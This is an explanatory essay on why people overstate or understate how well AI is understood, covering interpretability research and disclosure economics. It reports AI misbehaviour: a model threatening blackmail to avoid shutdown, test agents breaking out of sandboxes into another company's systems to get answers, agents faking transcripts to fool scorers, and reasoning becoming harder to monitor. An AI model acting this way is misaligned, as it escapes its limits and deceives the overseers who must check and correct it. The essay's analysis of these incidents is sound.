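# Strategic incentives to overstate or understate how well AI systems are understood

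## What it means to say that an AI system is understood

People who build, sell, study, regulate or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) often make claims about how well it is understood, and many of them stand to gain or lose by what they claim. A company may win a hospital's business by saying that it can explain its system's decisions. If a patient later sues over one of those decisions, the same company may do better by saying that nobody could have foreseen it. Such incentives can lead people to claim more or less understanding than the evidence supports. To tell whether they have done so, one has to know what they were claiming, which is hard to determine from the word "understood" alone.

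In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), stated that the model "can explain every token it produces", a token being a word or a piece of one. In September the American news site Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that experts at the leading AI companies "admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it".

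Both claims are about neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. In a language model, the input numbers stand for text, and the answer is usually a prediction of the next token. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training program compares the network's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to improve them, and repeats this until the predictions are good. Steerling-8B has about eight billion weights. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" their models. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard makes a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener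 can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

Guide Labs built its model so that the network has to route its work through about 33,000 concepts that the company supplied and roughly 100,000 that the network learned itself, with a residual channel for whatever fits neither. The concepts feed into the final prediction by a weighted sum, so the company can compute exactly how much each one contributed to a given token. On text held back from training, the concepts accounted for over 84 per cent of the contribution, and the residual for the rest. This calculation explains only the last step, from concepts to token. The network gets from a prompt to a set of active concepts through a learned computation like those inside the models Axios wrote about, and a list of influential words and training sources does not describe that computation.

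The companies in the Axios column, for their part, know a good deal about their products. They chose the data, wrote the training code, and set their models tasks to see what happens. So each claim is partly right. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), an essay from a venture capital firm, comes to the same verdict on the wider quarrel: researchers fully understand the building blocks and still cannot fully explain what a trained model has learned. (A firm that invests in AI has its own stake in the matter, which has no bearing on whether the point is correct.)

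### Five meanings of "understood"

There are five kinds of knowledge about an AI system: how its makers built and trained it, how it behaves on average, why it gave one output, what its internal mechanism is, and what it will do in new conditions. The same five kinds apply to a dog. Its owner may know its breed and how she trained it, and that it barks at the postman most mornings. She may or may not know why it bit one visitor in May. She almost certainly does not know what happened in its nervous system at that moment, and she cannot yet be sure how it will react to a new baby.

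Of these, knowledge of building and training is the most complete, at least for the builders. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who take a course on such code come to understand it. After training, researchers can also read off every weight and recompute every step. Even so, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing works. They explained this gap in terms of compression. Three rules are enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, although the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has found a comparably short way to judge a position in Go, and the networks that play Go well are as complicated as the game. On this view, to understand a mechanism is to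 have a description of it short enough to hold in mind and accurate enough to work, and a full list of weights is accurate but not short. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts and activity, has since found such descriptions for fragments of large models.

A company can measure how reliable its model is on average without knowing how it works, by running it on ten thousand test questions and counting the errors. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), on machine learning in astronomy, describes a view on which nobody needs to know the inner workings of a black box to establish that it is reliable. That seems right, but an average does not explain an individual decision. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) separates a "global" question about a lender's model (what information is crucial to getting a loan?) from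 a "local" one (why did the model turn down this applicant?). A rejected applicant wants an answer to the local question, which a 95 per cent accuracy figure does not provide.

Some methods, such as LIME, which Demichelis describes, explain a single result by estimating which words or pixels most influenced it. LIME's inventors conceded that such an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. A model's own account of how it reached a result may not be reliable either. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a language model wrote that it had run a calculation, but researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined its internal workings and found no evidence that it had.

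Predicting how a system will behave in new conditions is another distinct skill. A vision system whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow may come to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, an example that Demichelis takes from the LIME paper. Such a system will score well on any test in which the wolves also stand in snow, but it is likely to fail on a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. A user could predict this failure from knowing that the system responds to snow, but not from the test score alone. Still, knowing the mechanism is not always necessary or sufficient for prediction. People predict their friends' behaviour quite well without neuroscience, while meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but cannot say much about the weather on a particular day three weeks ahead.

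The two claims from 2026 hardly conflict once these meanings are separated. Guide Labs was talking mostly about single outputs, while Axios was talking about mechanism and new conditions, in particular what models might do once companies release them to work with other AI agents.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, and the right remedy depends on why they cannot. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises a 2016 paper in which the technology scholar Jenna Burrell traced opacity to intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law at Oxford, calls these three sources deliberate secrecy, a literacy gap, and technical complexity, and gives a response to each.

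Technical opacity is the opacity that remains even for a trained person with full access to a system. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes it from shallower kinds because it affects experts as well as users. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, divide it into two kinds. A system is opaque in practice if it has too many connections for a competent engineer to check, or if a new version arrives before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They consider virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets opaque in both senses. "In principle" is a strong phrase here, because one of their grounds for it is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, which they could later learn. Cofone proposes partial disclosure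 as a remedy for technical opacity, since engineers who cannot explain an output can still describe the data that went in, the error rates and the tests.

A literacy gap makes a system opaque to people who lack the training to understand it, even though an expert could. A rejected job applicant may be unable to follow a scoring formula that any statistician would find simple. More disclosure does little for her unless she has a statistician on her side to explain it.

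With deliberate secrecy, someone knows how a system works, or could easily find out, but withholds that information. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect the tool because a company owns it, although its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. No advance in interpretability research would end this secrecy. The remedy is to make the owner justify it and to check whether the justification holds.

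Cofone's main case shows how much outsiders can learn about a system without seeing how it works. The American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital, and for years it resisted disclosing how the tool worked. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed against a refusal of coverage, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical, so nine in ten is not the error rate for all refusals. Still, such figures are part of a system's error profile, which is the pattern of its mistakes by type and by the group of people affected. The company could have released such figures without revealing, or even understanding, the model's inner workings.

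### Overstatement, understatement and motive

To overstate how well an AI system is understood is to claim more understanding than the evidence available at the time supports, and to understate it is to claim less. A claim that went beyond that evidence was an overstatement even if later research confirms it.

In 2025, commentators both understated and overstated how well one model's behaviour was understood. Anthropic's testers had given the model, Claude Opus 4, the role of an assistant at an invented company, with emails showing that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implying that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that the company "doesn't know why its machine went rogue". Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (2025) replied that the prompt had left only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, that 84 per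 cent of the completions described blackmail, and that "We know how LLMs work" (LLMs are large language models). Axios understated what Anthropic knew, which included the set-up and the model's average behaviour. Salvaggio's last claim, taken alone, is an overstatement, because knowing that a model produces text in keeping with its prompt does not explain what inside it led to blackmail in most runs and to something else in the others. He more or less grants this in his next sentence, which says that how models infer specific correlations from their training data remains opaque.

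Claims about how well an AI system is understood can misstate the evidence for different reasons. Suppose a sales manager wrongly tells a bank that her firm's credit model is fully explainable. If she has read the internal tests that show otherwise, she is lying. If she mentions only the one test that went well, she is using selective emphasis, which can give a false impression even when every sentence is true. If she believes the claim because her bonus depends on it and she has never examined welcome results closely, her bias is sincere. If she misread a chart and could as easily have misread it the other way, she made an honest error. These cases look the same to the bank. Proving a lie usually takes documents that show what the speaker knew. The bank can distinguish bias from honest error only over many claims, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the evidence, while biased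 ones tend to fall on one side.

Whether the credit model is explainable depends on the model, not on her commission. Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy, which logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. For most claims about AI, somebody profits from the claim and somebody else from its denial, so this reasoning would imply that both are false, which is impossible.

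Salvaggio separates the two questions better than most. He argues that AI companies profit from an air of mystery, and he accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of cultivating it. But he says Amodei's much-quoted statement that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" is, in context, accurate about the connections inside the network.

What motive does bear on is how much a person's word is worth when nobody can check it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after one hears it are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

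P(speaker makes the claim | it is true) ÷ P(speaker makes the claim | it is false)

Suppose a vendor would call its system too complex to explain 95 per cent of the time if that were true, and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. (All figures here are invented.) The ratio is about 1.06, so a listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should move to 51. The vendor's statement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence against it. Now suppose the vendor admits that it could explain the system and has chosen not to, and that it would admit this 20 per cent of the time if it were true and 1 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 20, so the listener should move from 50 per cent to 95. This is why a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the interests of the person who makes it, carries weight.

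A party's motives can also suggest what to check. Demichelis takes up Fabio Paglieri's proposal to ask of AI systems "Cui prodest?" (who benefits?), and values the question as a way to avoid taking big technology companies at their word. He also warns that habitual suspicion can lead to eccentric overinterpretation. Suspicion is safest when it leads to further questions, such as asking for a vendor's error rates when the vendor has reason to hide them.

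It can be hard to tell which statements are against the speaker's interest, because that depends on what each party might gain from each claim. An engineer who admitted that she did not understand her own bridge would suffer for it, but if Salvaggio is right, the same admission about an AI system can help sell it. The entries below are possible gains, not findings that anyone has acted on them.

| Who | Possible gain from "it is understood" | Possible gain from "it is not understood" |
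|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sales to cautious customers; lighter regulation | An aura of power; less blame for harm; cover for withholding design choices |
| Firms that deploy AI | Approval from regulators; decisions that look reasoned | A reason not to explain individual decisions; blame passes to the supplier |
| Investors | Higher valuations for products that look controllable | Demand for start-ups that sell interpretability tools |
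| Researchers | Credit for solving a problem | Grants and posts for work on an unsolved one |
| Campaigners | Grounds for holding companies responsible | Urgency for a pause or strict rules |
| Sceptics | An answer to talk of machine minds | An argument against relying on the systems |
| Regulators | Grounds for approving products, or for demanding explanations | A case for more powers and budget, or an excuse for delay |

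## How much is known about large AI models in late 2026

Whether a claim overstates or understates how well AI is understood depends on what researchers knew at the time. In late 2026, researchers know a lot about how companies build and test their models, are learning quickly about the models' internal parts, and still know little about what the models will do in new conditions.

### Training, tests and written reasoning

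Companies keep the designs of their most capable models, called frontier models, secret, so outsiders mostly do not know how they were built. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique on its model GPT-6 Astra that may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. Mills (2026) noted in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI's engineers presumably know which account is right, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

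Outsiders can learn far more about open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run and inspect. Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability results, covers open-weight models from companies including Google, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders can't be sure that findings on these models carry over to models whose designs are secret, though testingthewaters thinks it fairly reasonable to expect that some do (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026).

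Tests of a model's average behaviour work well as long as the model actually does the task. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by acting on a computer. The agents broke out of their sealed test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. A score from that run would not have measured the skill the test was for. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models for alignment (how well they stick to the goals their makers intended) "is starting to get really hard".

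The most convenient evidence about why a model produced a particular output is the reasoning that many models write down as they work. After the July break-in, investigators found a note in which one agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing the same, and it should continue. If the note faithfully records what led to the attack, it is a very clear explanation.

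Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reviewed the reports on the break-in to see what the investigators had to work with. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had researched how to fake or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale fakery in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better fakes. The word "interpretability" does not appear in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's own 51. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Henry concludes that the model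 looked unreadable partly because nobody was reading it, though he grants that the tools for looking inside a model during such an episode are young.

Monitoring of written reasoning may become less useful. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. Mills described Astra as better at avoiding monitoring, which makes it sound as if the model hides. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, that the company did not intend this, and that the model has not moved its thinking into a hidden layer. Either way, monitors have less reasoning to read. Agents also take more actions than people can follow unaided. The investigators of the July break-in had to give much of their analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

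### How researchers test an explanation of a mechanism

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as well as the text it produces. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared this work to biology on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that training, like evolution, produces complicated structures without any pressure to make them understandable to people.

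The simplest thing to study in current language models is a neuron, a unit that takes in numbers from earlier in the network and produces one number, its activation. The model multiplies the neuron's fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to a running total. Later layers use this total, and the last one turns it into a prediction of the next token.

new total = old total + (activation × the neuron's fixed list)

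A neuron whose activation is near zero barely changes the total, and a negative activation moves the total in the opposite direction from a positive one.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the neuron's activations. They look at the passages that activated it most strongly and propose what it represents. They then intervene, for example by setting its activation to zero (ablation), and check whether the model's output changes as they predicted. The intervention matters because a neuron might fire at every mention of Paris and still have no effect on what the model writes about Paris.

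*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, and an automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't explain the connection. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", so what look like two unrelated functions from its inputs are a single function when judged by its output.

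Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So a researcher can often follow how a small model recalls a fact, even though no single neuron stores it.

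### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

For several years most researchers had thought that single neurons were a poor place to look, because so many of them fire on apparently unrelated text. They turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activity in one part of a model as a sum of separate "features":

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

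Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the strength of that pattern at a given moment. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so they have only a few features to look at for each token. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

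One way to measure how much the features capture is to replace the model's real activity with the autoencoder's approximation and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single point usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought few people outside the field realised this, because papers reported the damage as an increase in "loss", a measure of how wrong the predictions are, which made it look small. In a good model, reducing loss slightly takes a great deal of extra computing, so even a small increase is equivalent to a large cut in computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power is difficult, and that researchers did not know how to judge the quality of an autoencoder.

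Nanda's team at Google DeepMind then tried sparse autoencoders on practical problems and reported negative results in 2025. In one test, which involved detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better than one that used the autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. *AxBench*, a comparison of methods for steering what a model writes, similarly reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

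In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that the team was moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems on which it could measure its progress. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated settings. That same month, Google DeepMind released what Axios called the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, and described them as "a microscope" that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". The two statements are compatible, because the tools can be useful and still fail to show most of what researchers want to know, but someone who read only the announcement of the tools would probably overestimate them.

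### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade interpretability researchers that neurons are tangled, wrote that the evidence for this had been misread. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

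In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines the most famous tangled neuron, which he and others had found in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by "superposition", the idea that a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated things into the same one only because they don't interfere with each other. If that is right, the combinations are arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the network with something like a sparse autoencoder before studying it. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

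He also trained a version of the network with the same size and training data but with ordinary design improvements from later years. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version. For language models, he argues that most neurons that seem to detect a jumble of unrelated things became that way by gradually detecting more during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" and so looks unrelated to anyone who has not seen the steps in between.

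His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the models, the tools and the test of what counts as interpretable have all changed.

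Cammarata says openly that the 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. It varies with what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. The audit tool also makes mistakes. It flagged some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata would have preferred to give no overall score, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

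In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the idea more formally in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model relies mainly on a small minority of its neurons at any moment, although Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies here.

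Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron fired just as strongly for Utah. A harder test replaced a neuron's real activity with activity a model guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage done by ablation, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. The agents could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons really do have several meanings.

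Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise online and sharp criticism from other researchers. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, adds that he said the work was interesting but did not much change the big picture. The summary also quotes two harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

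Nanda's reported objections are about what the figures mean. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he called neural networks "only kind of a black box", and he does not hold that models are impenetrable. He and Cammarata seem to disagree about what "readable" means and how much the tangle mattered. For Cammarata, a neuron is readable if a person can say what its activations have in common. Nanda appears to require more, presumably some understanding of what the network does with those neurons. Cammarata also thinks the tangle was the main reason for pessimism, so that without it researchers can study networks directly and make fast progress. Nanda's team had named other obstacles, such as the size of current models and the length of their reasoning, and those remain even if every neuron has a clear function.

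Cammarata and Nanda are closer than the headlines suggest, because Cammarata also says that his news is not a full solution and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. One way to make progress on the dispute is to test whether readable neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that chosen neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steer a model about as well as trained methods do, and they help an auditor find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. These respectable results fit Nanda's lukewarm verdict at least as well as Cammarata's excitement.

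### What share of a model the explanations cover

Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neurons whose function he could name, while Hilton's 0.01 per cent is an estimate of how much of a model's whole working anyone understands. Both figures could be right, just as someone could know what nine in ten employees of a large company do and still have no idea why the company dropped its best product. Hilton's figure is also an expert's estimate of something that would be hard to measure exactly.

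To keep the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent, Tigges and colleagues had to keep 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, or thousands per token across all layers. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open-weight models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within a family of models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Lillicrap and Kording asked for a description short enough to hold in mind. By that standard, larger models are harder to understand in this respect, even if each neuron is easy to label.

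Results also differ between models. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which its author calls highly experimental, found that most neurons in the small model Gemma-2-2B were active much of the time and had several meanings. Neurons in small models may be harder to interpret, or the author may have used a stricter definition of a single meaning. Until researchers agree on a definition, any percentage of "understood" neurons should be reported with the definition used.

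### Prediction in new conditions

Understanding how a model works internally is valuable partly because it can reveal what tests of behaviour miss. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who looked only at the test scores would wrongly expect that nobody could recover it.

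Such successes are still piecemeal. In a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes, researchers hoped that reverse-engineering models might one day let them anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had yet built. In the neuron studies of 2026, researchers try only to describe what neurons do on text that they have collected or can write, and an agent several hours into an unfamiliar task may be in a state that none of this text resembles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September of AI's growing abilities that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", which fairly describes what is known about models in new conditions.

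### What one can reasonably claim

A company can reasonably say that it knows how it built its model and how often the model fails on a given set of tests. An interpretability researcher can say that most neurons in several open-weight models have functions people can describe, at least when the neurons fire strongly, and that interventions often confirm the descriptions. Neither can reasonably claim to know how a frontier model reaches its more complicated decisions, or to reliably predict what it will do in a situation unlike its tests.

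Claims that researchers understand 90 per cent of a language model, or can now read its thoughts, overstate what is known. A vendor that cites readable neurons as grounds for promising that a model will never do something is also overstating. The claim that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these systems is an understatement. A company also understates what is known if it says it cannot explain anything about a harmful output when it has the transcripts, the test results and full access to the weights but has not looked at them. In 2023, the claim that researchers could interpret hardly any of the neurons in a language model was consistent with the best published figures. Anyone who says so now is ignoring much of the evidence published since.

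## Why silence and professed ignorance can pay: the economics of disclosure

A company that says less about its AI system than it could is betting that outsiders won't assume the worst. Since the early 1980s, economists have been working out when that bet succeeds. Their models deal with sellers in general, but most of the reasoning applies to AI companies.

### Why silence can give a seller away

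In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, the economist Sanford Grossman (1981) imagined a man selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that he has counted them. He can't lie, but he may say nothing. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, so he may as well tell them the exact number, even if he has no competitors.

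The same thing happens with companies that sell a diagnostic AI model to hospitals. Suppose each model's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a hospital pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If all the companies kept quiet, the hospital would pay each of them 0.5, so those above 0.5 would gain by publishing their figures. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing.

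Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. He also considered the case where the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman then presents his best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An AI company with fifty test results and room for five in its brochure would do the same. A hospital that knows about the other forty-five can allow for them, but one that thinks the company ran only five tests will be misled, even though every figure in the brochure is true.

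Grossman asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose information add anything to laws against lying. Under his assumptions they don't, because buyers are suspicious of silence, which pushes sellers to disclose anyway. If those assumptions held for AI, regulators would only need to ban false claims. But he assumed that buyers know the seller is informed, that they can check a statement for free after the sale, and that they reason as shrewdly as the seller does. He also assumed that buyer and seller never meet again, but he did so to give the seller the strongest reason to hide things. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must also be able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which hardly any buyer of an AI system can do.

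Claims are often hard to check. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but when the doctor in Grossman's example claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, nobody can say exactly what would prove him wrong. Even if he had real evidence, a patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. The claim "our model is interpretable" is closer to the doctor's claim than to a statement of a diamond's weight.

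Grossman's remedy for such cases was a warranty. A buyer who can't judge quality can usually tell whether the product failed, so a confident seller can promise to pay if it does. In his model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI company that knew when its model would go wrong could offer a similar warranty against errors. A refusal would be only weak evidence that the company lacks this knowledge, though, because Grossman's basic model assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, whereas hospital staff can easily misuse a good diagnostic tool.

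Silence may also protect trade secrets. In lecture notes on models of disclosure, Kevin Smith of Stanford University, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describes what happens when publishing has a cost, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose that publishing costs a company 0.1 on the hospital's scale. Companies below some cut-off stay silent, and as a group they are worth half the cut-off on average. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so

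cut-off − 0.1 = cut-off ÷ 2

and the cut-off is 0.2. Companies with quality below 0.2 keep quiet, and the hospital values them at 0.1. Smith thinks that costs of this kind are the likelier explanation for silence when managers plainly have the information, as when they black out parts of a contract before filing it. Much of what AI companies keep to themselves about the design of their models may be of this sort.

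### When outsiders can't tell whether the seller knows

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling might also stop because the seller may have nothing to disclose. A company that hasn't measured its model's quality can't publish a figure, and it usually can't prove that it has none. Companies with bad figures can then keep quiet and hope that hospitals assume they haven't measured.

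To see how well this works, let q be the probability that a company is informed, and let x* be the price a hospital pays when it hears nothing. An informed company publishes if its quality is above x* and stays silent otherwise. So two kinds of company are silent. A fraction 1 − q of all companies are uninformed, and their quality averages ½. A further fraction q × x* are hiding a quality below x*, and theirs averages x*/2. The hospital pays the average over both kinds:

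x* = [(1 − q) × ½ + q x* × x*/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q x*]

Multiplying out gives

q x*² + 2(1 − q) x* − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

x* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability that a company is informed (q) | Price of silence (x*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the price hospitals pay for silent companies falls to zero and Grossman's result returns. In this model, hospitals pay the right price for silent companies as a group, so the hiders gain at the expense of the companies that really are ignorant. Those companies are worth 0.5 on average but get only 0.41 when q is 0.5. An honest, ignorant company would therefore pay for a way to prove that it doesn't know.

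Suppose a company knows its model's quality is 0.3. If hospitals think that nine in ten companies know their model's quality, they value a silent company's model at 0.24, so this company publishes. If hospitals come to think that only half of companies know, they value a silent company's model at 0.41, so this company stays silent. A company with bad news therefore gains when outsiders become more willing to believe that companies don't know how good their models are.

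Dye's model assumes that everyone already agrees on q, so the idea that a company might try to lower it is an extension of his model. A company can't lower q much by announcing its own ignorance, because a company with something to hide would say the same. It gains more when people whom outsiders trust say that AI is a mystery. They may be right, and the company doesn't have to say anything.

q also depends on the question. Very few people, if any, can say how a frontier model reaches its more complicated decisions, so q is low for that question. q is close to 1 for the question of how often the model made mistakes last year, provided the company keeps records. A listener who rightly accepts ignorance about the mechanism may also excuse silence about the error rate.

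Companies sometimes reveal by accident that they were withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Managers then gain less from silence and may release information showing that things aren't as bad as investors fear. Suppose a newspaper reports that a diagnostic model misses 30 per cent of tumours, and the next day the company publishes an internal test from a year earlier that found it missed 20 per cent. In defending its product, the company has also shown that it was withholding the result.

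Smith thinks Dye's model fits drug trials better than company earnings, because outsiders don't know when a company gets trial results, whereas managers must always know something about earnings. Tests of unreleased AI systems look more like drug trials. Once a system has been on the market for a year, a maker that claims ignorance is more like a manager who claims to know nothing about earnings.

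### When it pays not to find out

Dye's companies are informed or not by luck. Real companies can often choose. Suppose that a company is about to release a model that has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2. (The figures are invented.) If the flaw is there and the company leaves it in, it will cause harm of 100. Fixing it costs 50, and a test that is certain to find it costs 1. A company that knew about the flaw must pay for all the harm, while one that did not know pays only 30 per cent. A company that finds the flaw will fix it, because 50 is less than 100. Its expected costs are

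- with the test: 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11
- without the test: 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

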